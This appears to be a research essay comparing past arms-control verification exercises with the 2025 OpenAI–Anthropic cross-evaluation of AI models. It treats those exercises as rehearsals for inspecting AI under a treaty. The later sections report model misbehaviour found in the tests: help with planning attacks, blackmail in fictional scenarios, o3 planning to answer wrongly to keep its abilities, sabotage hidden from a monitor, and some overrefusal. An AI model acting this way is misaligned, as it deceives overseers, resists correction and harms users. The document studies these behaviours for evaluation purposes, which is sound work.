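But wanting to ratify did not settle how to measure a test, which the two sides had argued about for years. The experiment probably shaped the protocol's methods and may have led to its earlier completion. Most seismologists in Amramina and Pilipenko's account believed that Washington had promoted CORRTEX only to delay a full ban. If they were right, the experiment mostly removed an excuse for delay, and a protocol based on seismic stations might have been possible without it.

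### The Geneva experts' tests of a global network

Other seismologists had been preparing for a full test ban since the 1970s. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976 to study how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). Its members, experts from governments and research institutes, met for only a few weeks a year, but hundreds of people in many countries built stations and data centres to try out its proposals.

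In the first of the Group of Scientific Experts' three technical tests, in 1984, countries mainly exchanged figures that their own analysts had read off seismic recordings, as Console (2025) explained in the talk *The GSE Story*. Other countries had to trust those readings. Sharing the full recordings would let anyone redo the analysis, much as two AI testing teams can settle a disagreement by comparing logs. The Soviet Union proposed exchanging such data in August 1986, the same summer NRDC's first station began recording. The second test, on which the group reported in 1992, used full recordings.

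The group designed its third test to resemble the real operation of a monitoring system. The plan, *GSETT 3* (1994), still referred to a "potential" test ban treaty. The network started continuous operation on 1 January 1995, 20 months before the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The experiment ended on 20 February 2000, when the treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna took over the work (North and Stead, *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*). GSETT-3 was the only one of the four exercises to hand a working system to a treaty body.

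Several people moved to the treaty organisation along with the work. Ola Dahlman, a Swedish defence researcher, chaired the group from 1982 to 1996 and then led the organisation's working group on verification until 2006, according to the Asan Institute. The Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal was a task leader in that working group from 1997 to 2016, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian research institute. He also organised a five-year effort by specialists from about 20 countries to make the network better at locating explosions.

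The group did not bring about the negotiations. Governments had kept it going for most of two decades without agreeing on a full ban, and they finished the treaty only after the Cold War had ended. The treaty has still not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first have not done so.

There is better evidence that the group's work affected the quality of verification. The treaty's monitoring system uses four technologies: seismic stations, ocean sound sensors, sensors for very low-pitched sound in the air, and stations that collect radioactive particles and gases. For political reasons, the group could work only on seismic monitoring. Ringdal (1996) judged it the most developed of the four, largely because of the group's work.

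Political timing cannot explain this difference, because the same negotiators handled all four technologies in one treaty. But the comparison exaggerates what the group achieved, because seismology had a head start. Scientists already ran stations to study earthquakes, and Western countries had been using a seismic network in Norway to watch Soviet tests since 1968. Ringdal was also assessing work in his own field. Still, designers modelled the other three networks on the seismic one, so the group's experience also benefited the technologies it had not tested.

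### Trial inspections at chemical plants

Private companies made many of the chemicals that negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted to control. The companies made them for civilian purposes and did not want to reveal how, a problem that AI negotiators would recognise. Canada (1987) studied what resources an international inspection body would need and found that estimating them would require trial inspections of existing plants.

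The negotiators were continually revising a draft treaty they called the rolling text. Following a working paper of September 1988, countries began trying out its inspection rules at home. Lewis (1989) reported in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* that by March 1989 the United States, the Soviet Union, Sweden, Hungary, Italy and Brazil had each held a trial, and up to 15 other countries were planning one. The American trial lasted three days at a West Virginia plant owned by the Dutch company Akzo, which had volunteered. Government officials ran it under an agreement with the chemical industry's association.

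West Germany described its own trial inspection in detail to the Conference on Disarmament (1989). Government experts acted as an international inspectorate at a plant that made about 30 products, one of which would be subject to the treaty. They visited on 24 January 1989 to agree on the rules, and much of that visit concerned confidentiality. Five of them carried out the whole inspection on 9 February.

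| Information | What the inspectors could do with it |
|---|---|
| General description of the plant and the chemical | Take it away |
| Quantities, detailed plans and test results | Read it, then leave it locked up at the plant |
| Names of suppliers and customers | Read the documents with the names covered |
| Temperature, pressure, additives and duration of the reaction | Nothing; the host kept these pages closed |

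The inspectors chose where to take samples and watched as three laboratories analysed them. They also mixed the samples and tested the mixture for elements such as phosphorus and arsenic, which would have pointed to banned chemicals. Finally, they compared the plant's purchases of raw material with its output. For example, a plant that buys 60 tonnes of raw material, each of which should yield 1.5 tonnes of product, should make 90 tonnes. If its records show sales of 75 tonnes and a stock of 5, the inspectors have to find out whether the missing 10 tonnes became waste or went somewhere else. The figures at the German plant agreed within the margin of error.

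The trial also exposed weaknesses in the method. Staff could switch the plant to a different product within a week and route liquids through many pipes and tanks, so the inspectors found it hard to follow the chemical through the plant. The company could also have made the same chemical in uninspected buildings. The German experts thought falsifying the figures would be nearly impossible at a large company, where many records depend on each other, but they did not claim this about small firms.

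The trial produced the kind of figure Canada had lacked. According to Lewis, diplomats thought West Germany's proposal for spot checks on chemical plants might mean several thousand inspections a year. If each inspection took five inspectors one day, 3,000 inspections would take 15,000 working days. If each inspector spent 100 days a year on site, the agency would need 150 inspectors, not counting preparatory visits and travel.

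Other trials dealt with challenge inspections. Between 1988 and 1990, Britain held six practice inspections at government sites, some of them sensitive. According to Hansard (1990), the record of Britain's Parliament, the aim was to test whether the country could demonstrate compliance while protecting its national security. Britain presented the results in Geneva in July 1990 in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. A month earlier, East Germany had submitted a *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990). Other countries that reported trials between 1989 and 1992 included Egypt, New Zealand and Australia.

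The convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 (SIPRI, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). Its rules for challenge inspections allow managed access, as long as the host makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The British trials practised managed access, so they are a plausible source for some of the detail. The trials are a less likely source for the rules on confidential documents. The draft the German experts were testing already allowed the host to keep some documents locked up on site, and nuclear inspectors already examined some information only on the host's premises, as Greco (1991) notes in *The Protection of Confidential Information under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*.

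Ralf Trapp is an example of someone who brought experience from the negotiations to the treaty body. He advised the German delegation during the negotiations and wrote a study of verification that included a table of the national trials. According to the biography in his *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, he then spent 13 years at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where he helped develop inspection procedures and choose and train inspectors. The biography does not mention him taking part in a trial inspection, so his career shows more clearly how experience passed to the treaty body from the negotiations than from the trials.

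The main political steps came before the trials. The United States proposed challenge inspections in 1984, Britain put forward its own version in 1986, and the Soviet Union accepted the American plan in principle in 1987. Greco attributes the new momentum to international pressure after the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war, and to better American–Soviet relations. In September 1991, after more than two years of trials, *Arms Control* (1991), by the US General Accounting Office, still listed challenge inspections, the hardest question, as unresolved. Greco saw a growing tendency in Washington to want a limited right to refuse such inspections.

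The trials probably did more to win over industry. Pierre Morel, the French diplomat who chaired the talks in 1989, expected the trials to get companies used to official inspections. By 1991 the big Western industry associations supported the treaty in principle, provided it protected their secrets, and were meeting negotiators regularly in Geneva. Greco thought their involvement could help governments build support for the treaty at home. The associations had other reasons to cooperate, such as wanting to influence the rules, so the trials only partly explain their support.

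The Akzo trial is the closest precedent for a company exercise that prepares for state inspection, but it differs from an AI cross-test in two ways. Government officials did the inspecting, and they were testing the rules of a treaty that states were already negotiating. Two AI companies could partly make up for the second difference by testing the rules in a published draft, such as the agreement Scher and colleagues proposed, but they would still have no negotiators waiting for the results.

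### Whether practice made a difference

All four exercises came before a treaty, so they are a biased sample. Learning whether joint exercises help would also require studying exercises that no treaty followed and treaties reached without an exercise. The 1987 INF Treaty is an example of the latter, since the two sides agreed on intrusive inspections without a joint trial of the kind they held for nuclear tests. Even enemies can therefore agree on a treaty with strong checks without a joint exercise.

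Inspectors can also practice under an earlier, more limited treaty. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, where more was at stake. Baker recommends starting AI verification the same way, with an incomplete system that states can extend quickly when they want to. Company exercises could help build such a system, but in Baker's cases states learned mostly by carrying out real inspections.

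The effect of the Joint Verification Experiment is difficult to isolate because American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in mid-1988, the same summer as the experiment's explosion in Nevada. Either the experiment or the site visits could have made officials more relaxed about foreign inspectors by 1990.

The Geneva experts' work is the best evidence that it is worth preparing before politicians are ready. The experts had a government mandate, reported to a conference, and kept the same chairman for 14 years. An American–Chinese cross-test would more closely resemble the NRDC project, in which private scientists depended on two governments for permission. NRDC got permission in Moscow in six days, but nearly a year after signing the agreement it still hadn't persuaded Washington to let its Soviet partners visit the stations in Nevada.

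## Past joint exercises that led to no treaty

The seismic stations in Kazakhstan and the trial inspections at chemical plants are easy to cite as precedents because treaties followed them. At least four other government-backed joint exercises ended without a treaty. One brought together weapons scientists from the United States and China, which makes it the closest precedent for an American–Chinese cross-test.

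### American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, spent years trying to build ties with the Los Alamos weapons laboratory before the US government approved a formal exchange programme in July 1994. Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos until 1997 and took part in these events, recounts them in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Hecker wanted to begin with shared scientific research, which he considered the best way to build trust. The State Department limited the programme to safeguarding nuclear material and stopping the spread of weapons, and a group of officials from six agencies oversaw it. As a result, Hecker says, the Americans lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons researchers.

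American and Chinese laboratories held workshops from 1996 and began joint projects in 1997. Their main demonstration, in the summer of 1998, was a system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material in a vault near Beijing. Prindle (1998), who managed the China projects at Sandia National Laboratories, describes how the two sides divided the work in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. The Chinese provided the room, the material and the instruments that measured it. The Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software, but no money. In another project, the two sides practised part of checking a nuclear test ban by comparing methods for using traces in the air to work out what an explosion had released.

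The American and Chinese sides learned how each other's systems worked and drafted a shared glossary of technical terms. Eighteen scientists travelled 28 hours from China's weapons academy to a workshop in Beijing on how American laboratories help control nuclear exports. The US embassy valued the workshop as its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

The Chinese also refused a 1996 American proposal to jointly analyze seismic signals from mining, which was meant to keep mine blasts from being mistaken for nuclear tests. The weapons academy said this was outside its remit. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests feared, with good reason, that the data could reveal how large those tests had been. According to AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, American visitors had gathered information about the geology and depth of China's test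 tunnels that later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons. Hecker recounts that Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, brought rock samples home from a visit in the early 1980s. The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe thus arose in an exercise with no treaty at stake.

The programme ended in a spying scandal. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China held detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. A committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox, set up in 1998 to investigate satellite launches, also investigated this. *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, which summarised its findings, listed "extensive interactions" with American laboratory scientists among China's ways of collecting secrets. Washington then discouraged contacts, and Beijing broke off all contact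 with the laboratories.

*Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a report from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, replied that elaborate controls were in place from the start. Livermore had taken part and was defending itself, but the informant did come forward before the first workshops, so the evidence he brought cannot have leaked through them. It could have come from earlier visits or from another source. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained warhead information by espionage and had probably used it to inform its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel also noted the potential value of the laboratory contacts and asked for a separate assessment of them.

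Attempts to restart the programme failed over the word "beneficial". Hecker reports that a Chinese general wanted a letter from the US Department of Energy stating that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The official in charge of the American laboratories could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", because the Cox Report had made that impossible to say. The Chinese scientists resented that people in China, even friends and family, had come to believe their achievements were stolen. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang was still proposing that the exchanges resume with less sensitive work.

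China's civilian nuclear sector reused some of what the exercise had produced. Zhang's *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security* lists a second joint demonstration in 2005 and a 2011 agreement to build a training centre for nuclear security, which opened in 2016. Hecker believes that these improvements also reached the weapons sites, but he admits that the Americans cannot tell to what extent. The skill of guarding nuclear material carried over, but neither country has used the programme's work on verification in a treaty between them.

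The controls on secrets satisfied the people running the programme but not Congress. An American–Chinese cross-test would face the same danger, since any later leak of an AI company's secrets could be blamed on the visitors. If someone both sides trusted held a complete log of what each visitor saw, investigators could at least check the accusation. It would help to do this before the dispute became public, a lesson Mayhew and colleagues draw from the collapse of the INF Treaty in 2019, when positions became fixed after the accusations were made public.

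China's laboratories also worked with Russia's from the early 1990s, and Hecker found evidence that the cooperation was continuing in 2020. It mostly involved science relevant to weapons, with little sign of work on safeguards or export control, so scientists can evidently cooperate for decades without preparing for arms control.

### The Trilateral Initiative

Under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how inspectors could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons were built. The two countries already let the IAEA monitor some material voluntarily, but they could withdraw it at any time. The initiative was meant to make this monitoring permanent and extend it to material whose shape and composition were still secret.

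*The Trilateral Initiative*, by Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, describes four levels of ambition that the participants considered. The easiest was to accept only material that was no longer secret, and the hardest was to follow warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. The participants chose to accept plutonium in secret forms without trying to prove that it came from warheads.

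The participants looked for an instrument that could measure the plutonium without picking up any secrets, and found none. They decided to put the instrument behind an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement but shows the inspector only whether the object passes. The barrier would check whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum.

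Suppose a sealed container holds 5 kilograms of plutonium, with 6 atoms of plutonium-240 for every 100 of plutonium-239. If the site's minimum is 4 kilograms and the agreed limit for weapons-grade material is 10 atoms per 100, the container passes all three checks, which cover the presence of plutonium, its mass and its isotope ratio. The inspector sees only the three passes, not the actual mass or ratio, either of which might help someone design a bomb.

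The participants also had to decide how much cheating would matter. They took the loss of about 1% of the monitored stock as the point at which a country might gain a strategic advantage. They never formally adopted this figure, but they used it to plan inspections. If a store holds 10,000 containers and the owner has secretly emptied 100, inspectors who measure 300 at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one empty one. Negotiators of a limit on training compute would similarly need to decide how many unexplained chip-hours are too many.

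By November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to settling a model verification agreement, but both had new presidents, and neither administration wanted to continue. In Shea's words, they decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". A separate agreement on disposing of plutonium had already drawn political attention away. The two sides also disagreed about the form in which to submit their plutonium. The Americans wanted to submit the cores of their weapons whole, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a report of a seminar in Vienna, records that the talks on putting the model agreement into practice never took place.

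The project left two problems that an AI treaty with pass-or-fail tests would share. First, each party needed to be sure that nobody had tampered with the instrument. The favoured solution was for the inspected states to build several identical copies, and for the IAEA to take some away to examine and seal the rest. Second, the participants had not settled how to investigate when an object failed or what would happen to the remaining containers.

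Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for a real one. But the project's full final report and technical annexes stayed confidential, so later teams could borrow the idea of an information barrier more easily than the details.

### Britain and Norway

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which has none, took up that idea in 2007. British scientists had already measured the radiation from their own country's warheads. In 2002 they had also held a mock inspection in the area where Britain assembles and dismantles warheads, to find out whether they could admit foreigners who lacked security clearance. The inspection disrupted work and raised security problems, but they concluded that some access was possible.

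A Norwegian study group reviewed this work before the joint project began. It thought the British studies sometimes started from the technology at hand rather than from what inspectors needed to know. It also pointed out that weapons states had published little about information barriers, and that other states might not trust a device they had no part in designing. The reviewers noted that a host could cheat by removing material from a real warhead before the inspectors arrived, or by presenting a dummy that gave off the right radiation.

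Britain and Norway then designed an information barrier together, and each built a prototype. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they swapped roles, with Norwegians hosting the dismantling of a mock weapon and British scientists acting as inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The swap let scientists from a nuclear state experience an inspection as visitors whose view the host restricts.

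No treaty followed because nobody was negotiating one, so the outcome is poor evidence against the value of practice. The exercise is also weak evidence in favour of practice, since neither country had any reason to deceive the other. In that respect it resembles a cross-test between two American companies, which can show whether a procedure works when both sides follow it. The Norwegian reviewers also wrote down how a dishonest host would defeat the procedure, and such companies could easily do the same.

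Mayhew and colleagues give another reason to practise when no treaty is in view. Now that New START has expired without a replacement, they fear that states will lose the people who know how to negotiate verification. They brought together 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers for a three-day event that included a simulated negotiation over how to verify warheads. *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* likewise reports that the US government is funding programmes to prepare technical experts for future arms control.

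### Visits to biological sites

Contact between experts can also make distrust worse. In September 1992, after Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had kept a secret biological weapons programme, Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to open their biological sites to each other, starting with civilian sites, where visitors could interview staff and take samples. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the visits were a rare chance to learn what inspecting such sites would involve.

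British and American teams went to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to sites in the other two countries, including plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer. The three governments never agreed on how to visit military laboratories, the West's main concern, and the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. By most accounts, the governments trusted each other less afterwards. Western officials doubted that Russia had told them everything, and Russian officials voiced suspicions about the American sites.

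Visits to biological facilities are likely to leave suspicions unresolved. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, so a visitor who finds one learns little about the owner's intentions. A visitor who already suspects a weapons program will take spare capacity or an evasive answer as confirmation. Tests of AI models for dangerous abilities have a similar weakness, because skill at finding software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers.

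Visits that increase suspicion can still be useful. If Russia was still hiding something, the Western teams were right to leave with doubts, and the visits had achieved part of what an inspection is meant to do. But visits also need a procedure for resolving the doubts they raise, and the three governments had none that covered the military sites. The experience did not lead to inspections under the convention.

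### Whether earlier contact makes cooperation easier

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more hopeful about contact between experts, drawing on the history of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and RAND says that earlier contact between experts was an important reason this worked. A lack of contact impeded sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it. RAND infers that American AI safety experts should get to know their Chinese counterparts now, so that the two countries can cooperate later if they choose to.

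Other explanations also fit the Chinese and Pakistani cases. RAND itself notes that American officials feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks. Some contact with China already existed, since Agnew was visiting the Chinese test site when his hosts asked for help with the locks. He took the request to Washington, but according to Hecker, Department of Energy officials refused because they believed the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. Closer contact might have softened these objections but would not have removed them.

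RAND's advice is also not enough to support the claim that joint testing can serve as practice for verification. It suggests that non-technical subjects, such as how to manage risks, report incidents and define red lines, are safer because technical help with safety could also make Chinese AI more capable. Following this advice would mean postponing cross-testing, which is technical work. Meetings about incident reports might make a later cross-test easier to arrange, but they would not teach anyone how to run one.

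### Comparing the two groups

The table sets these four exercises beside the four that came before a treaty. Several entries involve judgement.

| Exercise | Was an agreement under negotiation? | Government backing | Protection of secrets | Relations | Treaty or protocol followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private seismic stations | No, Washington opposed a full test ban | Willing in Moscow, reluctant in Washington | Team switched off instruments during Soviet tests | Improving | Yes |
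| Joint Verification Experiment | Yes | Both | Governments agreed the terms beforehand | Improving | Yes |
| Geneva experts' seismic tests | Only in the last years | Many governments | Countries at first shared only their own readings | Hostile, then much better | Yes |
| Trial inspections at chemical plants | Yes | Strong | Hosts locked up or covered documents | Improving | Yes |
| American–Chinese laboratories | No | Both, under tight control | Strict rules that a House committee did not trust | Workable until 1999 | No |
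| Trilateral Initiative | Yes | Both, until the presidents changed | Pass-or-fail results | Workable | No |
| Britain and Norway | No | Both | Pass-or-fail results | Friendly | No |
| Biological visits | No, only a ban without inspections | All three | In dispute, above all at military sites | Suspicious | No |

Government backing does not distinguish the successful exercises from the unsuccessful ones, since all the unsuccessful ones had it and the private seismic project got little help from Washington. Protecting secrets was not enough either, since the Trilateral Initiative found a workable way to protect them and the United States and Russia still abandoned the effort.

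Good relations help, but countries on good terms, such as Britain and Norway, may have nothing to negotiate. Bad relations can end an exercise that is going well. According to the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, the United States cut back cooperation with Russia over the conflict in Ukraine but tried to keep the work on nuclear security going, and Russia declined further help with that work after 2014.

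The clearest difference between the successful exercises and the others is whether governments were negotiating an agreement by the time the exercise ended. They were in three of the four successful cases, and in only one of the others, the Trilateral Initiative. Like the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the Trilateral Initiative had government scientists, a measuring method under development and a document that was to use it. But the 1988 experiment finished while both governments still wanted the agreement, and the Trilateral Initiative finished after elections had replaced the leaders who wanted one.

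Companies probably should not count on a treaty being ready when their protocol is. The Geneva experts' work was still available after two decades of political delay because a standing conference had kept their group going, and an AI protocol would need a similar body to maintain it.

Eight cases cannot establish much more. If four of the eight are successes and a condition holds in four cases at random, there is a 24% chance that at least three of the cases with the condition will be successes. The difference for negotiations could therefore easily be luck. The result also depends on how one classifies the cases. The 1974 treaty on underground tests was awaiting ratification when the private stations opened, and someone might count that as an agreement under negotiation. All four successes and one failure would then meet the condition, and the probability of a split that favourable by chance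 would drop from 24% to 7%.

Even the 7% figure would be too generous, because the calculation treats the cases as independent. The same thaw between Washington and Moscow helped all four successful exercises, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Historians are also more likely to write about an exercise that led to a treaty, and nobody knows how many joint exercises left no record.

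## Joint tests of AI models so far, by companies and by governments

AI companies and government institutes have run joint tests only since 2024, so nobody can yet say whether a treaty will use what they learned. But the testers have published enough about what they did and what went wrong for readers to see how much of an inspector's job they practised.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own.

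Each team tested the other company's models through the public API, without access to the weights. Each company also relaxed some of the filters outside its models that would have blocked test questions. The models still had their refusal training, so the testers had somewhat more access than ordinary API users but less than they would have had with all safeguards off.

| | Anthropic tests OpenAI | OpenAI tests Anthropic |
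|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, and skill at hiding sabotage | Obeying the operator over the user, resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's training), made-up facts, and scheming |
| Main difficulty admitted | Test software built for Claude handicapped OpenAI's models | The automatic grader made mistakes, more often about Claude's answers |

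The two companies mostly studied propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it gets the chance. Checking a red line on ability would require tasks that measure how well a model can do the forbidden thing. Companies could practise this kind of testing through an API, but these two did not make it a main part of the exercise.

### What Anthropic's team ran into

In Anthropic's most laborious test, a version of Claude Opus 4 without refusal training played the user. It invented a setting, such as a financial firm or a water utility, and pressed the model under test. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude Opus 4 graded the transcripts without being told which model had produced them, although a model's responses occasionally revealed its identity.

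GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including by giving advice on planning attacks, and a simple direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most of these measures. It also refused harmless requests in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Bowman and colleagues warned against reading the scores as measurements. The auditing model started from 250 prompts that they called fairly arbitrary, so only clear differences between models were meaningful. That is enough for two companies looking for faults to fix, but not for a treaty that sets a threshold, because a threshold is an absolute number and different prompts would have changed every score.

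Anthropic also ran a second auditing agent, which chose its own approaches. It examined each model 50 times, taking about 100 turns and half an hour each time. The results mostly agreed with the first agent's, except that o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models. If two governments wanted different answers, each could use such a disagreement between methods to pick the one that gave the answer it preferred, unless a protocol had named the method beforehand.

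The biggest technical problem was scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. Anthropic had built its scaffold for Claude, and for the main audit it passed tool commands to OpenAI's models as plain text instead of using OpenAI's API mechanism for tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by claiming to use a tool and then ending their turn without doing so. The scenarios about deception and self-preservation relied heavily on tools, and the auditing model often failed to set them up as intended, so the team published no numbers for those scenarios.

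The same problem affected SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must finish a harmless main task and a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing the harmful one. Here Anthropic did use the tool mechanisms in both companies' APIs, but it could not carry the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. This probably hurt o3 and o4-mini most, because they reason at every turn. The Claude models succeeded at subtle sabotage far more often, and Anthropic attributed most of the difference to this limitation.

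To correct for this, the team divided each model's success rate on the side task by its success rate on the main task. Suppose one model finishes 60% of main tasks and 12% of side tasks, and another finishes 20% and 4%. The first succeeds at sabotage three times as often, but the ratio is one fifth for both, which suggests that the second model sabotages less only because it is worse at using the software it was given. If inspectors reported only the 4%, their result would partly reflect the quality of their own software.

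Another test put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone. Its designers had Claude's known problems in mind, so the team had to alter the scenarios before testing o3 and o4-mini. In the altered scenarios, o3 chose blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, but these rates cannot be compared with the other models' rates. Treaty inspectors would have the same problem if they had to alter a test to fit a particular model, and its owner would probably object to any change that made the model look worse.

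### What OpenAI's team ran into

OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions to test Claude's resistance to jailbreaks. It asked each in about 20 forms, for example translated into another language or rephrased as a question about history. The automatic grader rated Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 slightly less resistant than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI staff then read many of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the difference. Claude often declined by steering the user towards something legitimate, and the grader tended to mark this as compliance.

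Such errors could decide whether a party is judged to have kept a rule. Suppose two models both answer safely 95% of the time and the grader catches every harmful answer, but it wrongly fails 2% of one model's safe answers and 8% of the other's. The models would score about 93% and 87%. If a treaty set the pass mark at 90%, one state would be found in breach because the grader wrongly failed its model's polite refusals. OpenAI could find the grader's mistakes because its staff had the full transcripts, which a pass-or-fail system would withhold from inspectors.

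The two companies also had different ideas of a good answer. In OpenAI's tests of factual knowledge, with web browsing switched off, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models nearly always tried to answer, and got more answers right and more wrong. On one of the tests, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. As a hypothetical example, a model that answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right makes 15 mistakes, while a model that answers all 100 and gets 50 right makes 50. Given the same transcripts, a tester who counts mistakes would prefer the first model, one who counts correct answers would prefer the second, and one who uses the ratio would rate them equally.

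Testing the models on equal terms was also difficult. OpenAI's models accept instructions through a separate "developer message", which Claude did not have at the time. In a test where the model had to tutor a student without giving away the answer, OpenAI left this message out to keep the comparison fair. When it put the message back, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Leaving it out made the models easier to compare, but the test no longer reflected how developers would set them up. Treaty inspectors would face the same choice, and to check compliance with a red line they would need to test the version in use.

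OpenAI and Apollo Research designed tests for scheming that put a model in 13 situations with conflicting goals, such as a coding task that cannot be done. The testers ran each situation 100 times and counted how often the model took a forbidden action or lied about it. The average over all 13 can mislead, because a model that schemes in 90% of runs in one situation and never in the others averages about 7%, the same as a model that schemes 7% of the time everywhere. So OpenAI also counted the situations in which each model never schemed, schemed in under 5% of runs, and schemed in under half of runs. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models, even though the designers had built the tests to provoke scheming in a smaller OpenAI model. In one run, o3 planned to answer certain questions wrongly because it believed that a high score would lead its developers to remove some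 of its abilities.

### How much the exercise cost and what it settled

OpenAI found the tests "overall straightforward to run" and asked for standard scaffolding to make the next round easier. It thought government institutes were well placed to help with this. Bowman and colleagues welcomed the exercise as a precedent but wrote that it took a substantial logistical investment and some expertise in unfamiliar models, and they expected such coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They thought companies would make more progress by publishing their test materials for anyone to use, as Anthropic had already done with SHADE-Arena and the blackmail scenarios.

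They may well be right about safety testing. But publishing tests is a poor substitute for joint testing as practice for inspection, because a company that downloads a rival's tests and runs them itself never has to host a visitor or explain a refusal. A treaty body would still gain the tasks and a public record of how they went wrong.

The companies did carry out one part of a dispute procedure by exchanging results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. But they had little to dispute, because neither was trying to rank the models precisely and a bad score carried no penalty.

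Engadget reported that earlier in August 2025 Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools, alleging that OpenAI programmers had broken the terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. A testing partner that is also a customer and a competitor can lose its access for reasons unrelated to the test, so a treaty would need to protect inspectors from losing access this way.

### The 2026 contract

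The next year, the companies discussed a binding contract for such tests, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (21 September 2026). The South Korean broadcaster SBS, summarising that report, said the companies and their lawyers had worked earlier in the year to complete the contract. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* noted that each company would have promised to keep none of the other's data and would have tested only models already on sale.

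Other outlets reported this more firmly but contradicted each other. Rai described the companies as still negotiating, while Ehsan declared the deal dead. The Information's source did not know whether the companies had finalised it before OpenAI's security incidents that summer, and both companies declined to comment. It is fairly well established that lawyers worked on a contract and that it came close to being finalised. It is not known whether anyone signed it, and neither company has reported any tests under it.

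The contract is not public, but its text would interest treaty drafters more than most of the test results from 2025, because lawyers had to put a price on leaks and delays. The promise to keep no data also has a drawback, because if a tester deletes the transcripts, nobody can regrade them the way OpenAI's staff did when they found their grader's mistakes. Inspectors would need a rule that sealed the transcripts and left them with the host or a third party.

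Testing under a contract limited to released models also comes too late for some purposes. Once a model is on sale, anyone can misuse it, and the testers can only recommend fixes.

### Antitrust and Musk's proposal

Competition law may explain some of the companies' caution, since it restricts what rivals can agree to. SBS reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had long worried that this kind of cooperation between leading AI companies might break antitrust law. On 12 September 2026 he published an essay calling for the industry to coordinate on slowing AI development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support, and on 20 September paying subscribers filed an antitrust class action over it.

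The suit concerns an agreement about pace, which would affect what customers can buy and when. A cross-test of models already on sale doesn't restrict anyone's output, so it looks easier to defend, and OpenAI's policy chief saw no need for a waiver for safety talks. The risk probably grows if a bad result obliges a company to delay a release, because its rivals would then have a say in the timing. A rehearsal with real consequences would face this risk, but a treaty would not, because governments can write the exemption into law.

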